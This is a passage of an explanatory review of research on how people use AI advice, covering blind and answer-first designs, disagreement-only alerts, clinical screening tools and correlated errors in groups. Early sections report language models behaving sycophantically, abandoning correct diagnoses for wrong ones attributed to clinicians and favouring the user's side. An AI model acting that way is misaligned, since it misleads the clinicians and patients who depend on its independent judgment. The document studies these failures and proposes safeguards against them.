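| Qwen3-80B without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
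| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 26% | 6% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument from the clinician. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but also much harder to correct. By the earlier formula, its discrimination between good and bad arguments was about 1.2 without extended reasoning and 0.9 with it, so the extra reasoning did not make it better at telling them apart.

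A language model can abandon its first answer when someone suggests a wrong one, especially if the suggestion is attributed to a doctor. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 written cases, then suggested a wrong diagnosis and attributed it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. On the 600 cases from medical licensing-style questions, average final accuracy was 51.5 percent after the neighbors' suggestion and 29.8 percent after the clinicians'. The two messages differed in more than their source, and the gap was smaller when the researchers changed only the source for one model, GPT-5-mini. Across all the cases, its accuracy was 71.8 percent with the neighbors as the source and 64.9 percent with the clinicians. Most of the seven models were small, and the researchers ran the two OpenAI models with little reasoning,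 so these figures probably overstate the problem for stronger systems.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Researchers often measure it by how many answers the model changes, which has the same weakness as a person's switch rate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs how firmly the model held that answer. A model that rarely changes its answers may have held them firmly, and could be just as open to influence on a harder case. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) limits this problem by using only questions that the model can demonstrably answer correctly. A wrong opinion from the user still changed some of the answers, more often over several rounds of conversation than in a single exchange.

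### Keeping the model blind

Telling the model to ignore the person's answer, the simplest remedy, doesn't reliably work. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 60 disputes, such as roommates disagreeing over the dishes. The models always saw both sides' full accounts, and only the labels showing which side was the user's changed. GPT-4.1 tended to favor whichever side was labeled as the user's. Telling it to ignore the label reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and telling it not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side.

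People have the same difficulty, as Koehler and Beauregard's students did with advice they had already seen. But a model can start again in a new conversation that doesn't contain the information, which a person can't do. A hospital could use this to keep both opinions independent:

1. The software sends the case to the model in a new conversation, without the physician's answer.
2. It stores the model's answer and keeps it hidden.
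3. The physician studies the case and records an answer.
4. The software displays the two stored answers together and lists the differences.
5. The physician makes a final decision, and the software keeps both original answers.

The physician can answer before or after the model, as long as neither has access to the other's answer. If a language model writes the comparison in step 4, that model has to receive both answers and may favor the physician's. The physician should therefore see the model's stored answer, not just a summary of it. When Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 the answer of a blinded copy of itself, GPT-4.1 kept to that answer 83 percent of the time when the answer favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't.

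Blinding also fails if the case description gives away the physician's opinion, as when a referral note says "suspected clot". Leaving the model to remove such hints is risky. Christian and Mazor also tested decisions about people, such as loan applicants, and let GPT-4.1 write its own blinded version of each case. When they told it to ignore race and gender, about a third of its versions still contained gendered pronouns.

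For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnoses before entering one's own. This keeps the model's answer independent of the physician's, but a physician who reads the diagnoses immediately is getting upfront advice and no longer answers independently. Hiding the diagnoses until the physician has answered keeps both answers independent.

A blind model can't build on a good clinician's reasoning, and the 20-point gain from expert input shows that this loses some accuracy. The loss is probably less than 20 points, because some of the gain was copying and the physician can still combine the two opinions at the end. When the model does need the clinician's input, telling it that the clinician is unsure helps. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, a statement of uncertainty restored the accuracy that GPT-5 had lost to misleading input and preserved the benefit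 of expert input. But such statements did not consistently stop GPT-5 from repeating a clinician's most dangerous recommendations.

These experiments all measured what models produce, and none tested whether physicians make better final decisions when the AI has not received their answers.

### Blind advice on law-school questions and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used blind advice so that every participant would see the same text, which GPT-4o generated in advance. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered, saw the advice and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

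The experiment compared four versions of the advice. One was plain text with a short explanation, and another added a reminder to verify the information. A third highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high. The fourth gave only the reasoning, so participants had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows the results for LSAT questions on which the advice contradicted the first answer. Discrimination is calculated with the earlier formula.

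| Version of the advice | Accepted correct advice (H) | Accepted wrong advice (F) | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Answering first did little to protect the people who got plain advice. They accepted more than half of the wrong advice, compared with a fifth in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed. One likely reason is that the questions were hard. Only 36 percent of first answers were correct, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five options. Participants therefore had little reason to keep their answers. The fluent explanations may also have made the advice more persuasive.

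The reminder looks like the best of the four, but the evidence for it is weak. Its advantage over plain advice was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the study made 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. The advantage also didn't appear in the estimation task. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the versions. Overall, accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent, but people would have reached 62 percent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

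On the jars, participants moved more than halfway toward the advice in 61 percent of cases where it differed noticeably from their first estimate. People typically move only about 30 percent of the way toward advice. The participants' estimates did not improve, because the advice was often far off. Their average error was 46 percent before the advice and 47 percent after it.

Bo and colleagues argue that showing advice alongside the question can make over-reliance look artificially high, because crowdworkers have little reason to engage with the problem first. Their experiment can't test this because no participants received advice upfront. Among the experiments described here in which people worked with a language model, only the trial by Everett and colleagues randomly assigned them to see advice either upfront or after giving their own answer.

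### Analysis that builds up during the work

People often use language models for tasks that have no single answer to record. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) had 800 people prepare to negotiate with a militia member who controlled access to a refugee camp in need of food. Participants had 15 minutes to read 15 documents, then answered written questions about each side's aims, the limits of what it would accept and a possible deal. The researchers scored each person on how many points from an expert checklist they covered.

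One group got a finished AI analysis at the start, organized under headings that professional negotiators use. A second group got the same headings, left blank, and the AI filled them in as the participant asked questions. Of the two comparison groups, one had an ordinary chatbot and the other had no AI.

People with any kind of AI covered 3.7 percentage points more of the checklist than people without it. The group that built up the analysis scored 3.2 points higher than the group that received it finished, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 6.5 points (p = 0.060). The two groups differed more clearly in how they worked. Those who built up the analysis rated the preparation as less effortful (6.17 versus 6.55 on a seven-point scale). They also asked the AI for more kinds of analysis, such as how the other side might react or where the two sides' interests overlapped.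 Of the people who received a finished analysis, 37 percent never used the assistant.

The gradual design looks more like answer-first advice than the other design does, because people have some time to think before the AI's analysis appears. But they could question the AI from the first minute and did not have to record their own view. The groups also differed in who decided what the AI analyzed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The gradual design did not make people check the AI either. Across all three AI groups, only 2.4 percent of messages asked it to verify, defend or correct anything. More than half of the 1,712 people who started the study are missing from the results, mostly because they did not finish. Completion rates in these two groups were almost identical, though, at about 45 percent.

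The finished analysis was the same for every participant because the AI produced it from the documents alone. An analysis built from a participant's questions depends on what that person thinks to ask, so their first impressions have another way to shape the AI's output.

### Comments on a finished review

AI feedback can't be blind, since the AI has to read a draft to comment on it. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on such feedback, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference where researchers review one another's papers. They reduced the risk of copying by not asking the AI for a rival opinion. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

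The feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and the reviewer could ignore it. The feedback pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. A typical comment asked a reviewer who had called an assumption too strong to explain why it mattered. The AI read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms.

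Reviewers later revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favors the feedback, because the system sent none to reviews that were selected for feedback but already well written. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they still revised 22.4 percent of all selected reviews.

The evidence on quality is more limited. Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision in 89 of 100 pairs. But Thakkar and colleagues chose the pairs from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the feedback they received, so the figure doesn't represent typical reviews. Across all the selected reviews, feedback added only 14 words on average. It did not significantly change average scores or the share of papers accepted.

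These results suggest that AI feedback can make a judgment clearer without changing the verdict much. They don't show that delaying feedback by an hour is better than giving help during writing, because the control group received no feedback.

### People who rate AI output

Companies pay people to rate language models' answers, and use the ratings to train and test the models. If an AI helps the raters, its mistakes can end up in the ratings meant to reveal them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

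*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, tested ways to prevent this. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on 60.5 percent. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3 percent.

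The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they did better than unaided raters where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. Only showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, avoided this trade-off. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong (64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 without help). This raised the combined accuracy over all the sentences to 91.3 percent.

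Like asking for an answer first, showing evidence without a verdict is meant to make raters reach their own conclusion. It may work better because raters get useful information before they commit to an answer. In a later round with more practiced raters, however, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. These experiments varied what raters saw, not when they saw it, so none compared hiding the verdict with delaying it.

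People may be even more easily influenced when a labeling task has no clear right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people gave more than 7,000 labels on such tasks. Suggestions from a language model didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and shifted their labels strongly toward the model's. When the researchers graded the model against these labels, its score on some categories was as much as 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they graded it against labels from people who worked without suggestions. The reported effects compare labeling with and without suggestions, so they don't show whether delaying the suggestions would have helped. A delay would still be useful for grading a model, even if people then adopted every suggestion, because their first labels could serve as an independent standard.

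## What happens when the AI speaks only if it disagrees?

With disagreement-only advice, as with answer-first advice, the person first records an answer while the AI's prediction is hidden. The software then shows the prediction, as an alert, only if it differs from that answer, and the person can keep or change the answer.

An alert is a sign that the person may have made a mistake. In the earlier example of a radiologist who is right on 70 percent of X-rays and a program that is right on 80 percent, the program is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements. The chance that her answer is wrong is 30 percent before the comparison, 63 percent if she gets an alert and about 10 percent if she doesn't. If h is the person's accuracy on yes-or-no questions and a is the program's, then:

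share of alerts in which the program is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The program is right in more than half of its alerts only if it is more accurate than the person. A radiologist who is right on 95 percent of X-rays would get alerts from the same program on 23 of every 100, and the program would be wrong in 19 of those, so she would have good reason to dismiss most of them.

When the radiologist and the AI make the same error, as they do on 6 X-rays in 100 in the example, their answers match and no alert appears. The lack of an alert may even make the radiologist more confident in the wrong answer. The figure of 6 in 100 is probably too low, because it assumes that the two make errors independently, and an image that misleads a person may well be hard for a program too.

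The lack of an alert can also mean that the program never processed the case, or that a warning is still on its way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish screening service where a coding error kept 29 percent of women's mammograms from reaching the AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of a tool for Kenyan clinics showed only warnings. Clinicians who saw nothing waited in case a warning was still coming, so the developers added a green check mark.

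### Matching faces

Kokje and colleagues compared disagreement-only with upfront advice in the last of their three face-matching experiments. Eighty-six people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with upfront advice and 40 with disagreement-only advice, in varying order. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs, but participants didn't know this figure. They did know that in the disagreement-only condition they would see the AI's prediction only if it disagreed with their answer, and that a disagreement didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

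Accuracy with disagreement-only advice was 93.17 percent, not significantly different from accuracy with upfront advice. Both designs were significantly better than no advice. The table divides the decisions by type of error. Its totals and the accuracy for upfront advice are calculated from the published shares.

| Share of all decisions | Upfront advice | Disagreement-only advice |
|---|---|---|
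| Refused correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer after an alert | | 0.90% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer first, so no alert | | 1.92% |
| Total that ended with the AI's wrong answer | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |
| Correct | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Shared errors were about twice as common as wrong switches. They would have limited people's accuracy to 98.08 percent even if people had responded perfectly to every alert. Shared errors were also about twice as common as they would have been if people's errors had been independent of the AI's. People's first answers were wrong on 26 percent of the pairs that the AI got wrong, compared with 11 percent of the pairs it got right.

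In the breakdown, people with disagreement-only advice refused correct advice less often than they did with upfront advice, and they ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often. In Kokje and colleagues' own analysis, disagreement-only advice likewise made people significantly more accurate where the AI was right and significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Both results are the opposite of the abstract's conclusion that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

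The abstract's conclusion seems to come from comparing how often people agreed with advice they had seen. With upfront advice, people saw it for every pair, including easy ones where they would have given the same answer anyway. With disagreement-only advice, they saw it only when they had reached the opposite answer, so agreement was bound to be lower. The apparent fall in over-reliance, from 2.12 to 0.90 percent, has a similar flaw. The upfront figure includes mistakes people would have made without the AI, while the disagreement-only figure excludes them because they never triggered an alert.

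Participants were fairly good at telling correct alerts from wrong ones. Alerts appeared on about 15 percent of pairs, and the AI was right in 64 percent of those cases. People switched after 43.58 percent of alerts, accepting 59 percent of the correct advice and 16 percent of the wrong advice. That gives a discrimination score of about 1.2, compared with 0.43 for the average rates in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed. Participants may have done well because a second look at two faces often reveals a mistake.

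The wrong switches still lowered accuracy on pairs that the AI got wrong, from 74 percent for first answers to 62 percent for final answers. With upfront advice, people were right on 72 percent of such pairs. These percentages are imprecise because each person saw only three such pairs in each design.

After each alert, participants also rated their confidence in their second answer. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. When they accepted correct advice, they were no more confident than when they made either of those errors. Participants didn't rate their confidence with upfront advice, so we can't tell from the ratings whether disagreement-only advice reduced anchoring.

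The experiment had no condition in which people answered first and then saw the AI's prediction every time, so it can't separate the effect of answering first from the effect of hiding the prediction when it agreed with them. The participants were members of the public rather than passport officers, who compare faces for a living.

### Advice on request

In the other two experiments, people could request information. In the first of these, accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI's advice upfront or had to request it. People who didn't request the advice were less accurate than those who saw it upfront when the AI was right, but more accurate when it was wrong. The abstract's warning about under-reliance fits this experiment better, because people often missed correct advice by not asking for it.

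In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it for 12.0 percent of the pairs the AI got right and 19.9 percent of those it got wrong. After requesting the score, they agreed with the AI less and did worse when its verdict was right. Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice when they are undecided and for a similarity score when they doubt the verdict. That would explain why requests were associated with more agreement in one experiment and less in the other.

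### A safety net in German breast screening

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study in which radiologists at 12 sites could use AI software with a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the assessment.

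Radiologists used the software for 260,739 women, and the alerts led to the following results:

| Stage | Number of women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious, so an alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists who used the software detected an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't. The 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted an alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim may be too strong, because the second radiologist might have found some of them, and radiologists may read less carefully when they know the software will catch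 their mistakes.

The software also gave advice before a radiologist opened a mammogram. The worklist showed a "normal" tag if the AI considered the mammogram clearly unsuspicious, which it did for 59 percent of the women in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety-net rating. The estimated recall rate was slightly lower with the software (37.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 38.3), but the difference could be due to chance. Alerts can only add recalls, so any real reduction must have come from another part of the system, most likely the tags.

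Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, so mammograms were not randomly assigned to the AI group. Some radiologists used it mainly for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and their estimate held up under several alternative methods. A trial that randomly withheld half of the alerts would measure the effect of the safety net more directly.

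Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30 percent) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, compared with 19 percent of all the cancers found in the study. Radiologists also rejected about half of the alerts, and a planned follow-up of two to three years should show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. According to Vara's *PRAIM*, the manufacturer's summary of the study, 40 percent of Germany's national screening centers already use the software.

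The Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues gives clearer evidence about alerts alone. Radiologists did not see the AI's opinion until both had read the mammogram and the service had made its final decision. If the service had decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended a recall, radiologists reviewed her case again. Among 10,889 women, 1,345 alerts led to 55 recalls and 11 additional cancer diagnoses. The normal process had already missed those 11 cancers, so they were found because of the extra review. However, a second review without the AI might also have found some of them, since four had already been discussed once.

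### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician in Nairobi heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health's clinics. A specialist confirmed the defect.

AI Consult is a looser form of disagreement-only advice. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red rating with a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow triggers a notice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red triggers a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The model's input includes the clinician's answer, so its output is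 feedback on that answer, not an independent answer to compare it with. A green rating may therefore sometimes reflect a model's tendency to agree with the answer it is given.

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025, after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32 percent fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. The raters judged only what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

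Showing alerts was not enough to achieve these results. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent and could have been due to chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, including visits with clinicians who didn't have the tool, for whom the software ran invisibly in the background. At first, the figure was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so the clinicians who saw the alerts were resolving few of them.

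Penda then made several changes:

- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, because slow responses had often arrived too late to be useful.
- Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been finishing them after the patient had left to collect medication.
- Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and shared cases in which an alert had improved care.
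- Clinicians learned how their own rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues' rates.

Unresolved alerts fell to 20 percent of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. Penda assigned the tool at random, so it is reasonable to credit the lower error rates to the whole package of alerts, faster software, coaching and peer comparison, but the study can't show how much each part contributed. Comparing clinicians' rates is also risky because it rewards them for making red alerts disappear, even when the alerts are wrong.

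Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested the tool without additional incentives to use it, in a randomized trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit. Expert reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better when clinicians had the tool.

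The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20 percent of the alerts, partly followed 57 percent and ignored 23 percent. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than over-reliance.

Following every suggestion would not have been safe either. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues reviewed the system's use in 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of 1,469 visits. The system did not yet have automatic alerts, so clinicians had to click a button to get advice.

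### How many alerts are too many?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts without considering them properly after seeing too many false or trivial ones. Penda's developers ran into this problem during testing. Red alerts for missing details of a patient's history appeared so often that clinicians would have had to change how they worked to act on them all, so the developers relaxed the rule. Another fault made the software recheck the record whenever a clinician acknowledged an alert, which could trigger a series of inappropriate pop-ups.

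Most programs calculate a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an alert appears. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. Breast screening shows how much the results can vary. The Hungarian figures in the table come from *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, which reports on a service where the AI also flagged mammograms for another review after two radiologists had read them.

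| | Germany | Scotland | Scotland, stricter threshold (simulated) | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, as a share of women or cases | 0.9% | 12.4% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Recalls after alerts | 541 | 55 | 45 | 70 |
| Cancers found after alerts | 204 | 11 | 10 | 24 |
| Alerts per cancer found | 11 | 122 | 90 | 109 |

The German alerts look about ten times as efficient, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. They appeared after only one radiologist had read the mammogram, rather than two as in Scotland and Hungary, so there were more missed cancers to find. The German software also alerted radiologists only to the most suspicious 1.5 percent of mammograms.

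In Scotland, the stricter threshold would have avoided 449 alerts and 10 recalls but missed one of the 11 cancers. Whether it is the better choice depends partly on how long radiologists take to dismiss a false alarm. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63 percent of the alerts and recalled fewer than 1 percent of those women, compared with 31 percent when they spent two to five minutes. The most common reason for dismissing an alert was that the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram.

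A radiologist who quickly dismisses an alert may be using sound judgment or may be tired, and researchers can tell which only from later diagnoses. Researchers who count accepted alerts as successes and rejected ones as false alarms assume that the radiologists were always right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that people reviewing an AI's recommendations to recall women overruled many false alarms, but also some recommendations for women who later turned out to have cancer.

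The Hungarian clinics raised their threshold before regular use because radiologists didn't have time to review so many flagged cases. This cut the share of cases flagged from about 11 to 7.4 percent. The number of alerts can also change unintentionally. The Scottish AI recommended recalls for 14.6 percent of women, compared with 13.0 percent in earlier data from the same site, possibly because of an update to the mammography machines' software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in the UK, also found that the threshold needed recalibrating when the system began to process new mammograms.

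### Checking cases that raised no alert

If the program rates a case as harmless, no threshold will reveal the error. In breast screening, researchers can estimate how common such errors are from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening. In the study of Google's system, the AI detected only 25 percent of the interval cancers when researchers ran it on the original mammograms, so an alert would have been unlikely to help with the other 75 percent.

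Two smaller studies found a similar overlap. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the AI marked the right place in only three of 18 missed cancers, all in women who had previously had breast surgery or had markers left from a biopsy. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI correctly located 16 of 46 interval cancers and marked the wrong place in 11. When radiologists looked at the 46 mammograms again, they judged that 19 had shown no sign of cancer, so not all of the 46 were avoidable errors.

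A hospital can look for shared errors by auditing a random sample of cases in which the person and the program agreed. The study by Korom and colleagues in effect did this, because physicians rated visits whether or not an alert had appeared. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the last color AI Consult gave for that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
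|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

Red was a useful warning for everything except tests, where the color was unrelated to the error rate. But the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that the tool marked green for treatment. Some of these may not have been real errors, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one.

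A small audit can estimate how often the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen agreements and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number checked. In the face-matching experiment, about 2.3 percent of the answers that raised no alert were wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about seven errors. But the audit would correct only the errors in its sample, so checking a tenth of the agreements would find about a tenth of the shared errors.

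Reviewers should judge each case before learning what the person and the program answered, or the agreement may influence them too. Even then, they may make the same mistake as the person and the program, particularly if the image is misleading. Biopsy results and later diagnoses avoid this problem but take longer. In the study of 18 missed cancers, half of the women received their diagnosis more than 239 days after the screening that missed the cancer.

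## Do first answers given without AI keep a group from making the same mistakes?

Three radiologists who read the same X-ray and go with the majority can correct one another, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose each is right on 70 percent of X-rays. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3 percent and exactly two are right on 44.1 percent, so the majority is right on 78.4 percent. If they always misread the same X-rays, the majority is right on only 70 percent, the same as one radiologist alone.

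Error correlation measures where a group falls between these two cases, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If the three radiologists' errors are identical on half of the X-rays and independent on the other half, the correlation is 0.5 and the majority is right on 74.2 percent of all the X-rays. Errors can also overlap less than chance would predict. If no two radiologists ever misread the same X-ray, the majority is always right.

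### One program advising everyone

Suppose all three radiologists give a first answer and then see advice from the program in the earlier examples, which is right on 80 percent of X-rays. At the average acceptance rates found by Berger and colleagues, each radiologist is right on 80 percent of the X-rays that the program gets right and 56 percent of those it gets wrong. The radiologists are now more likely to make errors on the same X-rays, because each of them errs more often on the ones the program misreads.

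The table compares these radiologists with others who get no advice and with the very eager ones from the earlier example, who accept most contrary advice, right or wrong.

| Accuracy | No advice | Average acceptance | Very eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 70.0% | 75.4% | 80.4% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 83.6% | 80.6% |
| Majority of three, if final errors were independent | 78.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
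| Majority of 15 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The very eager radiologists are individually the most accurate, but asking three of them is hardly better than asking one. When the program is wrong, a majority of the three is right only 4 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for radiologists without advice.

AI advice is riskier for larger groups. Three radiologists with average acceptance rates do better with the advice than without it, because each becomes more accurate and their errors overlap only a little more. Fifteen radiologists do slightly worse with the same advice, because combining their independent answers already corrected most individual mistakes. However, the calculation favors the unaided groups because it assumes their errors are independent, when many people can misread the same misleading image.

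### Trainees who already made the same mistakes

In an experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital, medical trainees working without AI made many of the same mistakes, and AI advice reduced this overlap. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, asked 336 trainees to classify 30 lung scans as cancerous or benign. The trainees had first attended a workshop on ten example cases, where half of the trainees saw AI annotations. Half of each workshop group then saw an AI's estimate of the probability of cancer beside every scan they diagnosed. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

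The trainees worked alone. Afterward, He and colleagues combined the trainees' answers into every possible committee of three within each group and took each committee's majority vote.

| AI available | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee, if errors were independent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
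| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Without AI, a committee was less than three points better than a single trainee. Many trainees mistook the same harmless nodules for cancer, so committees called 42 percent of the benign scans cancerous. With AI during diagnosis only, that fell to 13 percent, but committees missed more cancers (22 percent, up from 18). The AI could make the trainees' errors less alike because it corrected a mistake many of them shared. Trainees departed from the AI's answer 67 percent of the time when it was wrong and 23 percent of the time when it was right, so they weren't simply copying it, though it was wrong on only five scans.

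For each error a trainee made, He and colleagues also counted how many of the 83 others in the group had misdiagnosed the same scan. The average was 47 without AI and 26 with AI during diagnosis. More accurate trainees have fewer errors to share, but that explains only part of the drop. If equally accurate trainees had made their errors independently, the averages would have been about 27 and 20.

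Giving trainees AI only in the workshop made them individually more accurate but slightly increased the shortfall. Perhaps studying the same ten annotated cases taught them to look for the same features. Their committees still did better than committees of trainees who never had AI.

The AI's estimate was on the screen from the start, so the experiment did not directly test having people answer first. It does show that people's answers can be correlated even when they are independent of an AI.

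Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* In their experiments, AI advice made people individually more accurate but also more alike, and it reduced the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. Groups simulated from the data did far worse with AI advice than without it. Knowledge that the AI lacks can be valuable. In an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, people often knew the right answer when the AI failed.

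The two results are compatible. Advice should help a small group whose members already share errors and often override the AI, as the trainees did, but hurt a large group whose members err independently and accept most of its advice.

### Would several AIs restore the variety?

Fügener and colleagues suggest personalizing the advice, so that an AI doesn't push everyone in the same direction. A hospital might also consult several AIs, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three language models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to a single source with some noise.

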